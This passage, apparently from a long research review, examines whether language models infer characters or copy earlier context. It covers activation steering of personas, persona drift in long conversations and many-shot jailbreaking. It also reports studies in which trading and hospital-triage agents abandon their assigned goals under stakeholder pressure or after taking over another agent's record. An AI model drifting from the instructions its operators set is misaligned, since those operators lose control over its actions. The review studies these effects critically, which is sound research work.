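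The term a·m stands for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. To find the vector, the researchers averaged the activations for answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average for answers that don't. They added m times this vector at one layer while the model ran. In the equation, steering works like a change in the prior, because it shifts the log odds by the same amount however many examples there are.

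The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1 − α)).

With γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, b = −4 puts this crossover at 16 examples and b = −8 puts it at 64. The table compares the equation with a copying baseline that has A = 16 and the same starting probabilities. To give the baseline a chance, it counts answers already labelled as fitting the persona (own illustration):

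| Examples | Equation, b = −4 | Equation, b = −8 | Baseline, same start as b = −4 | Baseline, same start as b = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 256 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

As before, the baseline hardly depends on the starting probability, but in the equation, doubling the initial log odds against the persona quadruples the number of examples needed. Steering lets an experimenter change those initial odds without changing the examples. If a = 4 (an invented value), steering with m = 1 would lower the crossover for b = −8 from 64 examples to 16.

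The crossover moved with steering, and the equation predicted it well. Bigelow and colleagues tested combinations of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, averaged the results over 100 random sequences per combination, and fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model. On held-out data from Llama-3.1-8B, predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

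These figures are weaker evidence for the equation than they seem. The researchers held out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, each with its full range of examples, so the fits show that the equation can fill in missing steering strengths but don't test whether it can predict the result at 128 examples from the first ten. Most of the curves also stay near 1 over much of their range, and any S-shaped curve with its midpoint in the right place would correlate strongly with data like that.

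The effect of steering is more informative than the correlations. To raise the average match, the vector has to push towards "Yes" on some statements and "No" on others, so it must interact with how the model represents the statement. A vector that only made "Yes" more likely would leave the average match at one half, for the same reason that counting does. Steering therefore suggests that the model internally represents something closer to "this speaker is a psychopath" than to "the answer is Yes", though a general tendency to reverse its usual answers would have the same effect.

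It is less clear that examples and steering change the same quantity. Steering vectors computed with several examples in the context pointed in a noticeably different direction from those computed with none, and had less effect when scaled to the same length. Steering too strongly pushed the answers back towards chance, and steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. Yan and colleagues could also describe the internal state of an instruction-tuned model in the same persona setting as a weighted mix, and the weights shifted with accumulating evidence much as a posterior would. But nobody knows the true prior of a real language model, so the weights can't be compared with an exact posterior as they could for the dice.

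### A task that no character explains

Bigelow and colleagues also tried a task with no persona. The model labels sentences of financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples rotate the labels, so each kind of news gets another kind's label. The same equation predicted the results with a correlation of 0.96, although the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas.

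Pretraining data presumably contains very few characters who label financial news this way, so a good fit to the equation can't be evidence of character inference specifically. As with the flipped labels in the first section, the model could have inferred a new rule or copied labels from similar sentences. The slower learning fits either explanation, because an unusual rule has a low prior and copying has to outweigh the labels' ordinary meaning.

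The result is harder to fit into the original theory of Xie and colleagues, whose proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt appeared in pretraining. Their small models failed on concepts that did not. "The labels have moved" may itself be a familiar concept, since pretraining text includes puzzles and codes in which words swap meanings. But if we can always add another concept after seeing the result, the inference account can explain any result, as can a copying account with no fixed definition of similarity. The persona results are better evidence because psychopaths and nihilists were in the pretraining text before anyone ran the experiment.

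### What post-training changes

If examples are evidence, it matters whether post-training lowers the prior probability of a bad character or removes the model's ability to play it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to find out by deriving a learning curve from Bayes' rule and reading off its parameters. With two hypotheses, the probability of the next example after n examples is

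p(n) = (ρ₁·P₁^(Kn + 1) + ρ₂·P₂^(Kn + 1)) / (ρ₁·P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂·P₂^(Kn)).

The priors are ρ₁ for the behaviour in the examples and ρ₂ for the alternative. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of an example under each hypothesis, and K sets how efficiently the model learns from examples. Suppose a behaviour has a prior of 0.01, with P₁ = 0.9, P₂ = 0.1 and K = 1. Its probability rises from 0.11 with no examples to 0.17, 0.46, 0.80 and 0.89 after one, two, three and four examples (own illustration). With K = 0.1, reaching 0.89 would take forty examples. With more examples, the probability levels off at P₁, so a lower prior only delays the behaviour.

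Arora and colleagues compared this Bayesian law with a power law and two other curves, first on small models trained on artificial documents like those of Xie and colleagues. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 and 0.114 for the other two. This is the best evidence for the Bayesian law, but its lead depended on how much data was used for fitting and on a simplification of the law. With 10% of the data, the power law did better for the three largest of the five model sizes. A version of the Bayesian law with more free parameters had an error of 0.182 on the 5% test.

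On seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the four curves fit almost equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, because curves with no Bayesian justification fit just as well.

They then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The post-trained model had lower priors for harmful compliance and for the three malevolent personas, but with enough examples the posterior for these behaviours still came close to its maximum. They take this as evidence that post-training changes only the prior and leaves the model's knowledge of each behaviour intact. This would explain why many-shot jailbreaking works, and would mean that more training of the same kind only raises the number of examples an attacker needs.

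The other fitted values in their appendix don't support such a clean division:

| Fitted value | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Learning efficiency K, malevolent personas | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Long-run probability P₁, personas | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Learning efficiency K, harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Long-run probability P₁, harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 |

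If post-training had changed only the prior, the two columns would be about the same. The persona values are the most surprising. The questionnaires are balanced, so a model that only counted "Yes" and "No" would level off at 0.5, and the pretrained model did little better than that. The post-trained model matched the personas almost perfectly. Inferring a character from questionnaire answers therefore seems to depend heavily on post-training, at least in this format and at this size. The pretrained model may handle chat-style questions badly, and it did worse in long contexts, so this comparison may underestimate what it can infer from more natural text.

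Another reason the harmful requests are a poor test of character inference is that Arora and colleagues made every harmful answer in the context begin with "Here is how" and measured the probability of that opening. A literal copier could learn it without using the rest of the answer. The curves also fitted this dataset worst. For several of the smaller models, the typical error was more than half the average probability.

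In their experiments on artificial data, post-training had more gradual effects. A small amount of further training on one favoured concept mainly shifted the prior towards it, and larger models needed more training before the shift occurred. With more training, the models also became worse at predicting the other concepts. Preference training, which rewards a model for favouring one kind of output over another, damaged predictions for all concepts, including the favoured one. It is unclear whether the training of today's commercial models is closer to the small amount or the large one, and fits to an 8-billion-parameter model can't settle this.

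### Do models pass a stricter test?

A learning curve can look Bayesian even when the process behind it is not. Falck and colleagues therefore tested a property that any exact Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If the learner sees 50 coin flips, then generates more flips itself and treats them as real, its prediction may move up or down in a single run. But the average prediction over many runs must stay the same, because the generated flips contain no new information. Statisticians call a process like this a martingale. The Pólya urn in the section on counting is an example, since its expected share of rude replies never changes.

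The test covered six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, and coins that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. When the models generated 25 more flips, most results stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4's fell outside it for two of the three coins. When they generated 100, more of the models drifted from their starting predictions. Most of the models also failed when the data came from a bell curve instead of coin flips, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task about symptoms and diseases written in ordinary sentences. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

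This is equally strong evidence against exact inference of a character and against the copying baseline, because both are Bayesian and both have the martingale property when the model samples from its unsharpened probabilities. The failures show that neither explanation describes these models exactly, but they aren't evidence for one over the other.

Small errors could also produce large failures. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of going wrong at each step adds up over a long run. With a 1% chance per flip, about 22% of runs would go wrong within 25 flips and 63% within 100 (our own illustration). Such a model might still approximate a Bayesian learner well over the length of one reply.

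Bigelow and colleagues' equation discounts later examples, which is another departure from exact inference. If the examples were independent, the hundredth answer should shift the odds as much as the first. But the discount may be sensible, because a hundred answers from one questionnaire aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Someone reading a psychopath's lines from a script would give all of the same answers, so after the first few dozen, further answers provide little evidence of whether the speaker means them.

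The martingale test would be easy to repeat on the persona questionnaires with a current model. The experimenter would start the context with eight of the persona's answers, then let the model answer new statements in random order, adding each answer to the context. If the model infers a character in an approximately Bayesian way, its match with the persona, averaged over many runs, should stay the same as answers accumulate, even as individual runs settle on the persona or on the Assistant. If the average moves, the model's own answers are changing its persona in a way that neither exact inference nor plain counting can explain.

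## Is persona drift copying?

In long conversations the average moves, often in the same direction each time. The urn calculation showed that this would not happen if a model only sampled from counts of its own past replies. But a conversation also contains the user's words and usually an opening instruction, so self-copying is not the only possible cause of the shift.

Persona drift may occur because the instruction that set up the persona loses influence as text piles up after it. The model may also copy the user's manner or repeat its own. A third possibility is that the conversation serves as evidence about who is speaking, making a confidant or a mystic more likely than the usual Assistant. Transcripts can look much the same in all three cases, so the direction of the drift and what stops it are better clues to the cause.

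### A fading instruction

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, one as the user and one as the agent. Each copy had its own system prompt (an instruction at the start of the context), such as "Always reply in French", and a short program scored how well a reply followed it. To measure drift without disturbing the conversation, they went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question and generated a new answer. Averaged over 200 conversations, the agent followed its own instruction less and less and the other copy's instruction more and more.

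The second result looks like the agent is either copying the user or inferring that people in this conversation talk that way. Li and colleagues removed the other copy's instruction and concluded that the instruction wasn't responsible for the agent's drift. This control doesn't rule out copying, because a user without instructions still writes ordinary English, which a model that copies could pick up in place of French.

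Their own hypothesis is that personas drift because attention to the system prompt decays. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the agent wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the share would have fallen steadily with every new token, whoever wrote it.

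This only shows that drift and decay happen together, so they also tried to reverse the decay. If the system prompt gets a share π of the attention, their method raises it to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest so that the shares still sum to 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20% (own illustration). This reduced drift at least as well as repeating the system prompt did, for the same loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test. But extra attention to an instruction should make a model follow it more closely whatever caused the drift, so the cause remains open.

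In the copying baseline, the instruction's influence also decays, because it acts through the starting probability p0, whose weight shrinks with every reply. But by the eighth round, an agent that has obeyed its instruction has seven of its own French replies to copy. Self-copying should therefore maintain an assigned persona after the instruction's influence has faded. If the persona drifts anyway, either the model must copy itself weakly or another influence must outweigh the self-copying.

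Drift can also level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three open models play customers of shops and airlines, and compared their token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 pursuing the same goal. The gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 usually reduced the gap, though in some cases it rose again. They attribute the stability to a restoring force because a large gap tended to shrink at the next turn. Pure noise would produce the same pattern, just as an unusually high die roll is usually followed by a lower one, so I trust the levelling off more than the explanation.

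### Copying the user and copying oneself

People also reuse each other's words, so a model's copying should be compared with that of a human speaker in the same conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models write one speaker's lines, from the sixth turn on, in dialogues from radio interviews, film scripts and a collection of everyday conversations. In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the human had. Instruction-tuned models generally copied less, although they repeated more names.

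Some of the agreement on style is probably accidental. Pretrained models rarely use words like "some", so they match any speaker who doesn't use them either. The models also distinguished between the speakers. On most measures, the first line they wrote resembled the earlier lines of the person they were replacing more than those of the other speaker.

Even weak copying of the user gives drift a direction. Suppose a copier with A = 16 starts with none of the user's manner, and each user message counts a quarter as much as one of its own replies. If q is the expected share of replies still in the original manner, N the total weight so far and w the weight of a user message, each round changes q to

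q · (N + 1)/(N + 1 + w).

The user's manner then accounts for about 9% of replies after 8 rounds and 35% after 100 (own illustration). Its share keeps growing, as it would if somebody kept adding balls of one colour to the urn.

Self-copying is easiest to see with single words. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often they inserted it, the more the models used it over the next 20 seconds. This seems like copying, since it's hard to see what character "purple" could be evidence for.

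*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that sentences with a higher initial probability usually gain more from repetition, whereas in the copying baseline the initial probability soon stops mattering. If models amplify initial differences in this way, self-copying can shift their output towards what they were already most likely to say.

Models reuse content as well as phrases. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had another model check GPT-5.2's replies in 150 real conversations, and it flagged 14% of the replies for relying too heavily on earlier ones. In one example, a user asked for a different data-analysis method, and the new code kept a setting from the old code that introduced a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length, all 96 flagged cases in the three main categories disappeared, so length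 alone didn't cause them. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the filler contained no earlier code or false facts to carry over. Regenerating the same replies with the original history would have shown how many of the problems recur by chance.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how much whole behaviours, such as refusing, persist from one turn to the next. They added the probability that a behaviour recurs after a turn where it occurred to the probability that it stays absent after a turn where it didn't. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. Across three open models, it averaged almost 1.6 for refusal and about 1.1 for false answers. On one set of requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time otherwise.

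However, the researchers had sorted the questions to put similar ones next to each other, and even a model with no memory of the conversation will refuse two similar dangerous questions in a row. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions. They take this to mean that persistence needs a coherent conversation, but the effect would also weaken if the sorting had produced much of it. Asking each question in a fresh context would show how much the sorting contributed.

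### Leaving the Assistant behind

The default Assistant can drift too, even though it may have no opening instruction to lose track of. Lu and colleagues measured this drift using the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different prompts per role. For each role they averaged the model's activations over its answers, and did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default Assistant minus the average for the roles the model fully played. A reply's position along this axis measures how Assistant-like the model is at that point.

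The axis nearly coincided with the direction along which the roles differed most from one another, so the subtraction didn't create it. It also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the Assistant end, the models more often claimed to be somebody else, sometimes with a human name and a birthplace. (They also limited movement along the axis, as a defence.)

Three frontier models then played users in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. In coding and writing, the target models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved far towards the end opposite the Assistant. This happened in all three target models, whichever model played the user.

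The target models had no system prompt, so a fading instruction can't explain the drift, although the influence of post-training might fade in a similar way. The number of turns can't be enough to explain it either, because coding conversations had the same turn limit. Self-copying doesn't explain why a model drifts when it discusses grief but not when it discusses code, so the difference must start with the user.

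Lu and colleagues found that an embedding of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message, and much less on where the model was before. If so, this counts against any account in which drift builds up turn by turn, including copying.

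But an embedding also encodes a message's topic, such as software or bereavement, so topic may account for much of the 53 to 77%. The regression didn't include the model's previous position. A more direct test would be to end a therapy conversation with a coding question and see whether the model immediately returns to the Assistant persona.

The experiment doesn't separate subject matter from wording. In one message that caused drift, the user told the model to describe the taste of the air when its tokens run out. In another, a user said their hands had shaken badly in a pottery class. These messages differ from questions about code in topic, vocabulary and the kind of response requested. Requests for a rougher, more ironic voice also caused drift, but the model may have been following an instruction. Researchers could test wording separately by rewriting the distressed user's messages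 in the flat style of a bug report and the programmer's in an anguished style. If the model copies the user, drift should depend on the style, but if it infers what sort of listener the situation calls for, drift should still depend on the content.

Identifying the character that replaces the Assistant would help show whether drift is copying. A model that copies should come to sound like the user, while one that infers a persona could just as well become a confidant who sounds nothing like the user. The axis doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures little besides distance from the Assistant. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, though models playing demons gave more harmful answers.

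### Long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* found drift in coding sessions, where Lu and colleagues had found little. Lu and colleagues scored replies to the coding questions themselves, while the *ContextEcho* benchmark interrupts the work with a personal question, such as which programming language the model likes best. It copies the context at some point in a recorded session, asks the question there, and discards the copy. Another model scores the reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like). Drift is the difference between this score and the score after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

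In the main comparison, 23 models went through one session of 1,242 user turns and answered questions at up to 12 stages. Seventeen of them lost at least 0.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.1 lost almost nothing. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points and GPT-6 lost almost none.

The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Over all 57 sessions in the collection, the main judge found an average drop of only 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges combined put the drop at about 1% of the scale, but they disagreed about whether scores fell or rose. They agreed more about which models drift more. Answers to questions about identity hardly drifted, so the models still described themselves as AI while becoming more willing to state preferences.

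Much of this is consistent with copying. Anthropic's models started adding preambles or formatting when told to output a bare command, and several other models gave far longer answers. Claude had written the replies in the main session, so the other companies' models were picking up a style from the text rather than repeating their own. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had similar effects, as expected if the model responds to how often habits appear in the text, regardless of how the conversation unfolds.

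Drift was also present by the first tenth of a session and declined slightly afterwards. A copier with A = 16 that has read 100 replies already gives them 86% of the weight (own illustration), so further replies would add little drift. But inference predicts nearly all of this too. In any real coding session, the replies read like those of a confident colleague who makes decisions, and a few dozen turns are probably enough for a model to recognise one.

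Compaction, in which a coding agent periodically replaces a long history with a summary, looks like a better test because it removes most of the wording a literal copier would need. Across 169 compactions, the average drift changed by only −0.03 points. But the researchers counted changes of up to 0.08 points, half the average drift, as no change, so they could have missed a substantial partial reset. The summary may also keep the manner of the history it replaces.

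A single corrective exchange of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models close to the top score. If the models were only counting earlier examples, one more would have had little effect. With A = 16 and 100 earlier replies, it would cut the weight of those replies only from 86.2% to 85.5% (own illustration). However, the exchange includes an explicit reminder that the model is an AI without aesthetic preferences, which practically gives away the answer to a question about its favourite language. It also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted. On other formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of persona worked just as well. The result is therefore evidence against plain counting, but poor evidence that the exchange restored a lost persona.

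Separating wording from persona is still hard, even when researchers try to do it. The benchmark's judge-free check counts features of wording, such as hedges, dashes and line breaks. *SPASM* (2026) instead asks simulated people questions, such as what motivates them, and compares the meaning of their answers before and during a conversation. But it uses text embeddings for the comparison, and these can change when the same motive is worded differently.

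### Two models in conversation

When two copies of one model talk to each other, neither has a partner with different habits to copy. Their replies effectively form one pool that both copy from, so copying should leave their average behavior over many conversations unchanged.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When models debated copies of themselves, the different models' average replies started in a similar region, but each model then settled in its own. Removing the assigned sides didn't change this. In a few cases repeated with new random seeds, the conversations ended up in similar places, whereas they should have scattered if the drift came from chance variation that got locked in.

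Copying could still have produced this drift. The shared opening statement presumably made the first replies alike, and each model may have returned to its own habits as the statement's influence faded. Exaggerated self-repetition would also favour those habits. But in both cases the habits come from the model's training, and copying explains only how the conversation reaches them.

The paper recounts a more extreme case, from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, that is harder to explain this way. In about nine out of ten conversations between copies of the model, the copies went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended up exchanging symbols with few words. An urn would end up there that often only if most of the first replies were already of that kind. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. That would mean extending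 a trend, which a model that only counts past replies can't do.

When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself. A copying account can accommodate these differences if some models have larger pseudo-counts than others, but it can't predict them unless the pseudo-counts are measured separately.

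The debates allow a rare comparison of how models talk with the opinions they state, because the models filled in a questionnaire about the topic after every turn. Their answers followed no single pattern. GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes became more supportive of it. In debates involving Grok 4.1, the two sides' replies became more similar while their stated positions remained different. A model can evidently adopt another's way of talking without adopting its views, as we'd expect if style spreads at least partly by copying.

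### What reminders can and can't restore

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reminders can keep a model in its assigned persona. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, four judges regularly rated the latest messages on a symptom scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

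Self-copying should have worked against this decline, because the early replies described many symptoms to copy. But some of the decline may be unrelated to the persona. A real student might also say less about her trouble concentrating once she had described her lessons and homework, and the experiment had no human students for comparison.

Repeating the full persona description slowed the later decline by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%. The model could see each of these messages for only one reply. The score fell by about 5 points on average between ratings with no reminder (a figure that includes the steep early decline), but hardly changed with one. The reply that followed a reminder stayed in the transcript, so a model that strongly copied its own replies would have had a fresh example to continue from. That example did little to stop the next fall, which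 fits a fading instruction better than self-copying.

The timing of reminders made no consistent difference. Some conversations got reminders on a fixed schedule, and others only when the score had moved by more than about 4 points. The second group usually got more reminders but did no better overall. If the model were mainly copying its own lapses, the extra reminders should have helped by leaving fewer lapses to copy. This is fairly weak evidence against copying, since neither group could get a reminder before the eighth turn.

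Content mattered much more. In another set of conversations, a separate model compared the student's current symptoms with the early ones and wrote specific instructions for the next reply, which slowed the decline by 87%. But that model had access to the student's scores on the same scale the judges used, so its instructions could target exactly the symptoms that were missing. A conversation can score well this way even if the persona would drift again as soon as the instructions stopped.

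Leins and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which models kept giving answers that fitted their persona when asked about it directly, while their spontaneous behaviour drifted. The opening description was evidently still available to those models, but it no longer shaped what they said when nobody asked about the persona.

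## Do agents copy the goals behind earlier actions?

Agents can also stop following an instruction they still remember. An agent's context is largely a record of its past actions, such as buying stocks or editing files, and the same action can serve different goals. If a model continues a series of actions that departs from its instructions, it may be repeating the actions or it may have adopted the goal that would explain them. When the stocks it has been buying are no longer available, a model that only repeats purchases should falter, while one that has adopted a goal should find new ways to pursue it. Most experiments count actions, so they rarely distinguish between these explanations.

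### A fund manager with conflicting goals

Arike and colleagues had models run a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt sets a goal, maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step is one quarter. The model receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and uses tools to look up emissions and to buy and sell stocks. The stocks fall into two groups, so no purchase serves both goals. In one sample quarter, analysts expect oil and chemical companies to grow by 8 to 11% and clean energy companies by less than 2%.

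News articles and emails then give the model reasons to pursue the competing goal, but never instruct it to. For example, a pension fund might complain that environmental principles are costing its retirees money. In a harder version, called goal switching, the prompt tells the model to pursue profit until the fund manages $5 billion, then to minimise emissions. The model must notice on its own when the fund reaches that threshold, after up to 64 quarters of buying the stocks it should now avoid.

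Drift through actions measures how much less of its budget the agent invests in stocks that fit the goal than it does in a baseline run. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in these stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio that remains in stocks that don't fit the goal. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

Four models from 2024, tested under pressure alone with a prompt that simply stated the goal, had action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A stronger prompt nearly eliminated the drift. It described the stated goal as the model's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other.

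This drift can't have started as copying, because the record contained no wrong purchases yet. Incompetence is also an unlikely cause. Under the simple profit prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The best explanation is that the model infers instructions, treating the context as evidence of what its employer wants. Emails from a fund's own stakeholders are such evidence. This explanation also predicts that a more emphatic prompt should outweigh the emails, which it did.

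Goal switching caused drift even with the emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction, even after 64 quarters. Across models, inaction scores were higher than action scores, so the models were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

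### Distance or repetition?

A long profit-seeking phase also moves the instruction further back in the context. To test whether this distance causes the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with a single user message of equal length that repeated one token. Except for Haiku's drift through inaction, drift scores were much lower than in the original experiment and rose only slightly with length. In a separate test, they emptied the context at the switch but kept the portfolio. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the phase, so a complicated portfolio isn't the cause either.

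In their other main ablation, Arike and colleagues kept the user messages but replaced everything the agent had written or done with a sentence of random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They conclude that models match the pattern of their earlier replies and that this explains drift better than distance does, though they call this ablation only suggestive.

That caution is justified. For the three models that drifted, the researchers correlated the scores in each ablation with the original scores across five phase lengths. With nonsense replies, the correlations were 0.16 to 0.81 for actions and 0.81 to 0.89 for inaction. With the repeated token, they were −0.48 to 0.53 for actions and 0.34 to 0.77 for inaction. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and only one does (own calculation). Any two scores that rise with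 length will also correlate, even if they rise for different reasons.

A bigger problem is that the drift score doesn't distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from doing nothing. In the nonsense test, an agent that answers with random strings calls no tools and buys nothing, so it gets the same maximum score as an agent that spends its whole budget on oil. The agent producing random strings has copied the form of the earlier replies without adopting a goal. The ablation shows that copying can stop an agent from following its instructions, but not that agents in the original experiment copied their purchases, still less that they had come to pursue profit. It would help to count the quarters in which a drifting agent bought the wrong stocks separately from those in which it made no valid purchase.

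Arike and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini continue Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record of profit-seeking quarters, and Sonnet continue GPT-4o mini's. Both records end with more than 95% of the portfolio in profitable stocks, so a model that copied purchases should drift about equally after either. Instead, GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's record than after its own, and Sonnet's action scores rose above zero after GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences weren't significant. If they are real, the reasoning in the records probably matters, since Sonnet may have reminded itself of the later goal more often than GPT-4o mini did. A model could benefit from those reminders by copying them, so the result doesn't favour inference over copying in general.

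Agents do copy the form of their earlier replies in other settings. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that attention from a token in one reply concentrates on tokens near the same position in earlier replies. When they deleted all but the latest round each time the history reached 12 rounds, Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tasks rose to 68.9, from 54.4 with the full history. A sliding window of similar average length reached only 64.9, so a shorter context doesn't explain the whole gain. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) also reports that models stick to their earlier reasoning about equally whether it was good or bad, as we would expect from copying.

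### Stock names that come back

Agents can copy earlier purchases literally only if the same stock names recur, and they do. Arike and colleagues and *Inherited Goal Drift*, which uses the same simulation, together print five complete lists of the stocks on offer in a quarter. These lists have 30 entries but only 17 different names, and the solar company RUN and the chemical company LYB each appear in four of the five (own count). After a few dozen quarters, an agent has presumably seen most names several times. But the simulation offers no investments in about one in five quarters, partly to stop agents from repeating the same output.

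In one published example, an agent that should be minimising emissions splits its budget for the quarter between two solar companies and two oil companies, XOM and EOG. Neither oil company is on offer, so the simulation skips both orders and half the budget stays unspent, which counts as drift. The agent probably copied the two names from its portfolio, which it had just looked at. But its decision to buy some oil looks like a response to pressure, because it had explained that it wanted to balance emissions against its stakeholders' complaints.

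Because the stock names recur, an agent could copy earlier purchases by name, but this doesn't show that it does. RUN is always clean and LYB is always dirty, so copying the name and pursuing the goal lead to the same purchase. Using new names every quarter would remove this overlap, but a soft copier could still follow the forecasts. If the earlier agent always bought the stocks with the highest forecasts, a later agent could do the same without recognizing any names or caring about profit.

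### Taking over from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* tested seven newer configurations from 2025, including two models each run with and without step-by-step reasoning ("thinking"). Its score describes the current portfolio, from 0 if all of it fits the goal to 1 if none does. Under direct pressure against a profit goal, all seven stayed at or near zero for 30 quarters, while GPT-4o-mini drifted.

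Each model then took over the record of a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted, and continued it for ten quarters. In a second takeover, GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 quarters cutting emissions, though it should have switched to profit ten quarters before the takeover. In the goal reversal test, each model worked from its own record. After it had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal in the original system prompt to cutting emissions, without telling the model.

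They also built an emergency-room simulation, in which the agent orders a queue of patients and must put insured patients first. News alerts and patient deaths push it to rank patients by medical need instead. The score is the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. This simulation also had two takeovers, one after pressure and one after a goal switch.

| Model | Takeover after pressure | Takeover after goal switch | Goal reversal | Emergency-room takeovers |
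|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Recovers | Adopts new goal | Recovers |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Incomplete recovery | Adopts new goal | Recovers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Names the goal, incomplete recovery | Incomplete recovery | Adopts new goal | Recovers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Drifts further | Incomplete recovery | Adopts new goal | Incomplete after goal switch |
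| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Names the goal, incomplete recovery | Incomplete recovery | Mostly adopts new goal | Recovers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Incomplete recovery | Incomplete recovery | Keeps old goal | Recovers |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Incomplete recovery | Keeps old goal | Incomplete in both |

Qwen and standard Gemini both bought the right stocks when they started from scratch, so incompetence can't explain why they kept buying the wrong ones after the first takeover. They could have been copying the earlier actions, or they could have inferred new instructions. The simulation sends a drifting agent articles that praise its new direction, and a model could conclude from them that the fund has changed its policy.

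Another test makes that conclusion less likely for Qwen. When the system prompt set a profit goal but a user message directly ordered the model to minimise emissions, Qwen followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two from the GPT-5 family. A model that resists an explicit order to change its goal seems unlikely to infer such an order from old purchases. Gemini usually obeyed the user, so this inference remains more plausible for Gemini. All the takeovers after pressure used the same GPT-4o-mini run, so its peculiarities may have affected the results.

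### Naming the right goal and failing to pursue it

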